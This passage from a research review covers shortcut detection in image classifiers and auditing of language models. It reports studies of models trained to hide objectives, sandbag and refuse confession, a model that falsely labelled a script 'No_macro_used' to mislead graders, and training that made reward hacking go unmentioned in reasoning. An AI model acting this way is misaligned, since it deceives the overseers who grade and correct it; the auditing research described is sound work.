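The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the two together, but a much lower one on either alone. It did better on the combined set because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH, so recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis. In the combined test set, roughly 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and roughly 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If ties within a hospital count as half, a rule based only on the hospital, which rates every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, has an AUC of (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated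 0.861 for a rule like this. They also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays.

The network trained on data from both hospitals still did better in Indiana than the other two networks, so pooling the data had not obviously harmed it. But the score of 0.931 would have led a new hospital to expect too much. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

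To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the gap, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate at 5% and varied only the share of cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
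| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the networks did as well in Indiana as at the familiar hospitals. As the rates diverged, the networks appeared to do better at the familiar hospitals but tended to do worse in Indiana. This is strong evidence about the cause, obtained without explaining any network.

Zech and colleagues made heat maps for the network that recognised hospitals, but not for the ones that detected pneumonia. Some maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 squares, on average 36 of them were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering the tokens would not have stopped it from recognising the hospital.

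The researchers found other marks only by looking at the X-rays themselves. Another network could tell whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards, without a mistake in 6,254 images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. Heat maps highlight particular spots, so they are poorly suited to showing inverted colours, which affect the whole picture.

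### COVID-19 models at other hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and, like the original groups, took the positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

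The models did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so losing half would mean a drop from, say, 0.98 to 0.74. Models trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first dataset also lost much of their performance, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

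DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause with heat maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the image edges and the outline of the heart. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to alter a negative X-ray until it resembled a positive one. This network made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but also changed the markers and borders.

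As with the horse tag, they checked these findings by editing images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds more, and none lowered them more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, raised the odds about 700-fold.

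DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be "a prerequisite to clinical deployment", much as Leslie had called interpretability a precondition for safety. They argued that a test at another hospital can miss shortcuts that exist at both. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so positioning could account for some of the models' score on the outside data. Zech and colleagues note that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube. Like the asthma rule, this pattern reflects treatment the patients had already received. It could hold at every hospital in a test and still make the network useless for untreated patients.

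The differences in markers and borders were also visible without any model when the researchers averaged the X-rays in each collection into a single picture. The study therefore does not show that explanations are necessary to find such differences.

### Whether heat maps could have predicted the drop

Neither X-ray study used heat maps to predict results at another hospital before testing there. A map that highlights a hospital's own token is a good reason to expect worse results elsewhere, but it gives little idea of how much worse. That depends partly on the new hospital's markers, machines and disease rates, which the map doesn't show.

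Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to a real test of prediction when they compared their original message classifier with one trained after removing many words unrelated to religion. The original scored higher on held-out messages (94.0% compared with 88.6%) but lower on web pages from other sources (57.3% compared with 69.0%). People recruited online saw explanations of both and chose which would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, whereas anyone relying on the held-out score would have chosen the wrong one.

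So explanations can help people predict which of two models will perform better when the data change. However, these participants were comparing a flawed model with a repaired one, and meaningless words such as "Posting" are easier to recognise as a fault than a highlighted diaphragm on an X-ray. In the X-ray studies, tests on outside data measured the drop in performance, heat maps suggested causes, and researchers confirmed them by editing images or rebalancing the data.

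### Shortcuts that nobody had mentioned

Most of these successes involved people who either knew about the shortcut or were experts looking for one. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether other people could use explanations to reject a faulty model. They trained a classifier on photographs in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The classifier learned to rely on the backgrounds. When shown pictures with no animal, it chose the animal paired with that background 97% of the time. Heat maps from the methods they tested emphasised the background.

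They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling classifiers of dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. With two of the three heat-map methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With the third, it was 3 for both. Most people noticed that the maps had not highlighted what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. A shortcut is harder to notice because the predictions on familiar images are right.

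The study also raised doubts about some of the maps, because certain methods produced almost the same map after the researchers replaced the weights in a network's higher layers with random numbers. These methods included some variants of the relevance propagation that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used, so it is all the more important that they checked the horse tag by cutting it out of the picture.

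A second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), focused on shortcuts that the user does not suspect. The researchers added one of three marks to images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of knees, photographs of dogs, and X-rays of hands, which the models used to estimate a child's stage of growth. To measure reliance on a mark, the researchers added it to images that a model had placed in other classes. A model counted as relying on the mark if it moved more than 85% of these images to the marked class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10% for every mark.

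They compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the mark, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and almost 0 for random ones. For the hand X-rays, the four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the model relied on the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 when it relied on the blur. The maps also highlighted tags that models ignored. On dog photographs with a tag, the scores were 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that ignored it. A person could hardly have told these models apart by looking at the maps, but pasting the tag onto another photograph would have shown at once whether a model relied on it.

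The researchers then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate classifiers of dog breeds. They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. They tested heat maps and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", for which the user supplies example images. Training examples show which training images most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median rating, where 5 means "definitely recommend".

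| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the shortcut model, and with one, only people who saw concept activation did. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the explanations were ineffective when the user did not know about the shortcut. That fairly summarizes people's final decisions, but unwarned participants who saw any explanation rated the shortcut model a point lower than the control group did, so explanations may have made them hesitate.

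Concept activation can only test for a concept that somebody has already thought of. The researchers tried a method that finds candidate concepts by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But its method involves comparing explanations of models with and without a shortcut, and a hospital that has bought one model has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

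These results are compatible with the discovery of the horse tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues were experts who could examine heat maps for a whole collection, including the many pictures that contained the tag. Someone who looks only at pictures without the mark is much less likely to find it. Adebayo and colleagues did not test the grouping method, which might have done better than single maps, at least for the tag and stripes.

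### Eighteen practitioners and a bird classifier

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, interviewed practitioners about how they look for faults in models, then built an interface based on their answers that combined heat maps with explanations in words. A user could ask, for example, how often the model relied on cactus pixels when it labelled a bird a Gila woodpecker, how often it was right when it did so, and how it classified pictures without a cactus.

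The researchers then gave the interface to 18 practitioners with different levels of experience and asked them to find faults in a bird classifier. Two-thirds succeeded. They switched between several types of explanation in their own ways, often forming a hypothesis from one picture and checking it against others. Some were overwhelmed by the amount of information or misread it, and settled on the wrong fault because it fitted what they already believed.

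This result is better than what Adebayo and colleagues found, plausibly because the practitioners could ask questions about many pictures at once. But the practitioners knew they were looking for faults, in a case the researchers had prepared. All of them also used the interface, so the study cannot show how many would have succeeded with only the photographs and the model's predictions.

### Checking the data instead

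Many shortcuts are visible in the data before anyone trains a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration described G-AUDIT, a tool for finding them, in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025). The tool received news coverage in July 2026, including Whitehead's *Johns Hopkins-FDA Team Builds Tool to Catch Hidden Bias in Medical AI* (2026).

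G-AUDIT gives two scores to each attribute recorded with the data, such as a patient's age or the year of an image. Utility measures how much knowing the attribute helps predict the right answer. Detectability measures how well a network can work out the attribute from the image. A network can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute has both. For example, if one clinic treats more cancer but its images look like those from other clinics, a network cannot use the clinic to guess the diagnosis.

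Drenkow and colleagues applied it to a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, where the task is to determine whether a lesion is malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

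The images' original height and width are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. A network could still detect them after the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers planted an artificial attribute that was as informative and as easy to detect as the original dimensions. In the worst case, relying on it could reduce the AUC by about 0.2 when the pattern no longer held.

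The score of zero for skin colour needs the same caution as a zero attribution for race in a risk score. It means that skin colour reveals almost nothing about the diagnosis in this collection, so a network has little reason to use it as a shortcut, but the network may still be more accurate for some skin colours than for others.

G-AUDIT's main weakness is that it can assess only what somebody has recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions two shortcuts in skin images, the ink marks that clinicians draw around suspicious lesions and the rulers they use to track growth. G-AUDIT would miss both unless someone had noted which images contained them, and it would have missed the horse tag for the same reason. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified almost invisible artificial marks, the kind on which heat maps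 did worst, but its developers had planted the marks and knew which images had them.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a method that does not need such records. It uses networks that are each trained to respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a network can separate a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but none in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Somebody still has to choose which properties to look for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free tool that summarises large collections of X-rays and suggests which ones a person should examine.

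Checking the data can show that a shortcut is available, but not whether a particular model uses it. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models trained on PASCAL VOC photographs. Only one relied on the tag to recognize horses, and the researchers identified it by examining and testing the models.

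## Finding the causes of faults in language models

Adebayo and colleagues added tags and stripes to their images so that they would know the right answer when they asked people to find the fault. Researchers test methods for investigating language models in a similar way, using what they call auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other people or models try to identify it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can compare investigators who have different tools.

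The fault in the best-known game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), was a hidden motive. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wanted a language model that would exploit the reward model's mistakes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the two stages of its training:

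1. The model learned from a large collection of text that included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so.

The chocolate in one of the model's omelette recipes was only a symptom. Investigators were trying to find the cause, which was that the model was exploiting what it took to be known errors in reward models.

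Three of the four teams succeeded. They had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, where the documents about the Oxford study described the fault in plain English. It is therefore unclear from the game how much they learned from the model's internals.

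Later experiments with AI agents suggest that the data mattered a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in an earlier study succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same text as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the Oxford documents. The first autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave agents a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, and trained it without those documents. Agents with only this tool and ordinary conversation could find the hidden motive, which agents with earlier tools had not done reliably. In a typical success, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. Other agents, which could search the text from the first stage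 of training, often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't improve their results.

A model's outputs alone are sometimes not enough to find a fault. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators with only black-box access could not identify which models had been made to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. The practice round mixed two sandbagging models with three normal ones. Including normal models is useful because an investigator who reported a fault every time would otherwise always be right.

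### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A game with one model is weak evidence about which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and falsely presenting a program as a complete solution when it contained only the answers to its tests.

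Each behaviour was planted in some models by training them on transcripts of 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones, and in others by training them on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them not to confess. One method used conversations with the confessions edited out. A stricter method also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. They trained one model for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions, which made 56 models.

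The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always hold ordinary conversations, and in most tests it had one other tool. It questioned a model until it had produced 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

The black-box tools were:

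- **Prefilling:** the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer, and the model continues it.
- **User sampling:** the model writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Text completion:** the model continues a piece of text outside any conversation.
- **Petri:** the agent reads records of 50 conversations in which an automated auditor tested the model for misconduct.

Sheshadri and colleagues also built scaffolded versions of the first three, in which another language model writes many different prompts and returns all the results at once.

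The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts activations from partway through the model into the words they would make most likely. Two steering tools added a direction to the activations, one to make the model more honest and the other to make it more likely to confess.

| What the agent had besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
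| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. The best white-box tools were activation oracles and steering towards confession, each of which beat plain conversation on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little.

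The white-box tools worked better or worse depending on how the researchers had trained the model. The next table compares the tools' average success rate with that of plain conversation.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Standard | 6.7 points higher |
| Transcripts | Standard | Less than 1 point apart |
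| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | Stricter | 3.8 points lower |

The success rate of the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also depended on the training. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with standard training against confession, and in 82.6% with the stricter training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. The hardest models were those trained on transcripts and then more strictly against confession. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

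A developer who tried these tools only on document-trained models would be much too confident in them. Nobody knows which of the four groups most resembles a model that has developed a fault by itself.

### Why good evidence didn't always help

Individual cases show that white-box tools can suggest what to ask a model about. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with conversation alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the scaffolded black-box tools.

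In other cases, a tool revealed relevant evidence but the agent still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

Agents often neglected a tool or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding helped so much because it produced varied prompts without relying on the agent to think of them.

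Misleading output could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they did not engage in, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions. Petri's records helped the agent discover that a model deferred to users who were wrong, raising its successes from 17 to 41 out of 64. But for models that withheld information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 to 37, because the agent relied on the records and asked fewer questions of its own.

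The third difficulty was turning evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that wrote test answers into its programs, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These were a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for that specific behavior. Agents also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described one model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery.

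The second and third problems resemble those of some practitioners studied by Balayn and colleagues, who were overwhelmed by information or settled on the wrong fault in the bird classifier. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak investigator by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. Their results are better evidence about how well this agent uses the tools than about how much information the tools contain.

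### Traces of narrow training

Auditing games may also make white-box tools look better than they are, because training a model intensively on one subject leaves unusually readable traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted facts or habits. They ran each model and its original version on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and, at each of the first five tokens, calculated

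δ = average of (activations after training − activations before training)

Suppose a layer has two activations. On a sentence about football, they are (1, 2) before the training and (4, 6) after. On a sentence about tax, they are (2, 0) before and (5, 4) after. The difference is (3, 4) both times, though the training concerned neither topic. A shift that appears regardless of the text is likely to reflect the subject of the training.

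Minder and colleagues converted these differences into words. They also amplified the differences by adding them to the model's activations as it generated text. When they did this to a model trained to express a love of cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about "cozy cat coffee".

An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

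The traces may be a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can predict those texts better by representing cakes all the time. In a test of this explanation, undoing the shift along the direction δ made all three models tested worse at predicting the training texts and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. With one unrelated text for every training text, the agents on average identified only the general subject. Such mixing may partly explain why AuditBench's transcript-trained models were harder to investigate, since half of their transcripts were ordinary conversations. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace.

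In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) checked whether some planted habits are easier to find simply because they are stronger. They planted three harmless habits in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared about equally often with every method.

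The tools' success still varied widely with the method used to train the habit into the model. The most realistic method, which worked the habit into data from the model's original training, often made it harder to detect. Training a new model on the outputs of one that already had the habit usually made it much harder still. No method consistently made detection easiest across habits, tools and models, so an auditor couldn't correct a tool's score by subtracting a fixed amount.

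Karvonen and colleagues suggested that planted habits can also stand out because they are unrelated to the conversation. To find a model's secret word, for example, an investigator can list the concepts active as its reply begins and look for one that has not come up in the conversation. The trigger of a natural fault, however, is usually in the conversation.

### Faults that nobody planted

Work on natural faults is less common, partly because nobody has the answer in advance. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, developed a test that they tried on both planted and natural faults. An auditor trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of its trainable numbers to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with fewer changes.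 They measure this with the ratio

R = score after limited training / score after full training

where the score shows how strongly the model displays the behaviour. If limited training raises the score to 32 and full training raises it to 50, R is 0.64.

The test distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. It also worked for a fault that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only in response to prompts that are hard to find. When 5% of the trainable parameters could change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in the model.

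Somebody has to suspect the behaviour and write examples of it, but the auditor doesn't need to know which prompts trigger the fault, and nobody has to interpret activations. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, and the natural faults they tested were already known from other research.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders to investigate unexplained faults in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model occasionally answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced the word with "champagne", which suggests that the mention of vodka did not cause the fault.

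In all five conversations examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The assumption that the user's first language was not English seemed to have become fixed in the model.

The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the users' messages in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, which would teach a model to look for hints of a user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The diagnosis is convincing, and developers could act on it by correcting the data. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report retraining the model without those examples, so they did not confirm the cause as directly as Karvonen and colleagues did when they renamed the inputs to `randomNum`.

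In another case, researchers had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, supported this account.

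The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. This affects how to correct the fault, because a model that relies on its own arithmetic instead of a tool's result needs different training from one that intends to mislead.

The researchers call a third fault answer thrashing. In one example, the model repeatedly calculated 24 but gave 48 as its answer. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer to the problem during training, and they used the autoencoder to investigate.

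These descriptions need checking because they often contain false details. Given a passage about Korean history, the autoencoder might name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several points in a text were more likely to be true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and built tests with known answers, including one that checks whether a description reveals that a model has made something up without saying so. Longer training worsened the results on some of these tests.

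### Guessing the cause

Researchers often defend tools like these as a source of hypotheses, which they can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues, who had found that three such tools did not help predict the effects of edits, also questioned this defence. They described four behaviours from the natural-language autoencoder study without mentioning the causes, and asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, for their five best guesses. Both models' training data predated the study, so neither could have read the answers. A third model judged whether any guess matched the published cause.

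The table shows how many times out of ten the published cause was the first guess and how many times it was among the first three. In the fourth behaviour, which is not a fault, Opus 4.6 seems to choose the second rhyme of a couplet by the end of the first line.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in the wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
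| Ignoring the tool's result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

The faulty translations, which seemed the most impressive discovery, were among the first three guesses in 16 of 20 attempts. An engineer without access to the model's activations could probably have found the same examples by asking another model for ideas and searching the training data for each one.

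The people who described the behaviours in this test already knew the causes, so their descriptions could have emphasised the facts that point to a cause, even without naming it. A developer who has just seen a strange reply in Russian may not know which facts are relevant. Four examples are also too few to support a general rule, although Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could usually guess the approximate cause of an unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts.

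If they are right, choosing among the guesses is the harder task. Anthropic could check the translation hypothesis because it had the training data, which most outside auditors lack. The descriptions gave its researchers a reason to prefer that hypothesis to the more obvious one about vodka, though the champagne test could have ruled out the vodka hypothesis without the descriptions.

Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may still be valuable for scanning large numbers of conversations for something odd. Nobody has a behaviour to describe then, so a model has nothing to guess about.

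### Shortcuts missing from the written reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning is an easier way to look for the cause of a fault, but it works only if the reasoning mentions the cause. During pre-release tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a case where it didn't. The model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called `No_macro_used` to "True". Nothing it wrote explained why. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about whoever would grade the work and meant the variable to mislead them.

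A person could have found the macro by reading the script, and the false label was suspicious in itself. The descriptions also suggested a motive, which is harder to confirm.

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to get a high score, also applied to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

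Suppose the model takes 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that this number rises by 26%, as the signs of hacking did. The number of shortcuts it doesn't mention then roughly quadruples, from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentions falls slightly, from 888 to about 801.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although both runs were small and neither produced a model that Google released.

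Google detected the increase in hacking because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. An engineer who had looked for hacking only in the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

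## Users who correct a message sorter and an image-captioning pipeline

The people and agents who audited those language models could question a model at length, and some could search its training data. An ordinary user often has only a wrong answer. An explanation might help that user work out what went wrong and describe it to the developer, or correct it directly if the system allows.

### Telling a classifier which words matter

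Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built EluciDebug, a program that users can correct themselves. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders by topic. The program shows which words led to each decision, and the user can add words, remove them or change how much they count. Kulesza and colleagues call this exchange explanatory debugging, and a survey, *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), describes it as the first framework of its kind.

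The program uses a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each folder a score and picks the highest:

score = P(folder) × product of P(word | folder) for every word in the message

P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

P(folder) is the folder's share of the training messages, and F is the number of times the word appears in that folder's training messages. The virtual count p, normally 1, prevents a word that has never appeared there from reducing the score to zero. The sums run over all words the classifier uses. EluciDebug shows each word's probability as a bar, which users can drag up to increase p.

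Suppose the classifier uses four words, the hockey and baseball folders are the same size, and the four words appear a total of 16 times in each. Adding four virtual counts makes the denominator 20 for both folders. A new message contains "season" and "Stanley" (hockey's championship trophy is the Stanley Cup). In the training messages, "season" appears 3 times under hockey and 11 times under baseball, while "Stanley" appears once under hockey and never under baseball.

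- hockey: 4/20 × 2/20 = 0.020
- baseball: 12/20 × 1/20 = 0.030

The classifier chooses baseball with 60% confidence. The user sees that "Stanley" has little influence and raises its virtual count for hockey from 1 to 6. The hockey denominator becomes 25, and the score becomes 4/25 × 7/25 = 0.045. The classifier now chooses hockey, again with about 60% confidence.

A user who could only move messages into the right folder would have to find several more hockey messages that mentioned "Stanley", and filing them would also change the counts for other words. EluciDebug adjusts p as the real counts grow, so that later training does not gradually cancel the user's correction.

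### Hockey and baseball messages

Kulesza and colleagues tested the program on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to make a classifier as accurate as possible, starting with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls and could correct the classifier only by labelling messages.

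The table uses the F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier finds every message on a topic and includes no others.

| Average result | EluciDebug | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the short word list used in the task | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

With the short word lists, each correction by an EluciDebug user improved the classifier about twice as much as a correction by someone who could only label messages. But the label-only group produced almost four times as many labels, and when the researchers retrained the classifiers using every word, those extra labels gave the better result. Explanations therefore seem most useful when examples are scarce, such as when a folder is new.

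The EluciDebug group's higher score for understanding is less impressive than it looks, because only that group could see a list of the classifier's important words during the test. Participants had to say how the classifier would sort 12 short messages about swimming and tennis, and why. Four of the 5.4 points separating the groups came from questions about words with no obvious connection to either sport, which the list made much easier. On questions about folder size, which also affects the classifier's decisions, the EluciDebug group averaged only 1.8 points out of 8, not significantly more than the other group's 0.6.

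The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of seeing the explanations from the benefit of the word controls. Someone who knows hockey could add "goalie" to the list without understanding how the classifier works.

### Guessing an image classifier's mistakes

EluciDebug can show its users the numbers behind a decision. Users of an image classifier usually get a heat map instead. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) tested whether heat maps help people understand a classifier's mistakes. They recruited 150 people online and showed them pictures that a classifier had labelled wrongly, along with the correct labels. Participants had to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options, four of them chosen at random. Some also saw five heat maps of the picture, made with three different methods.

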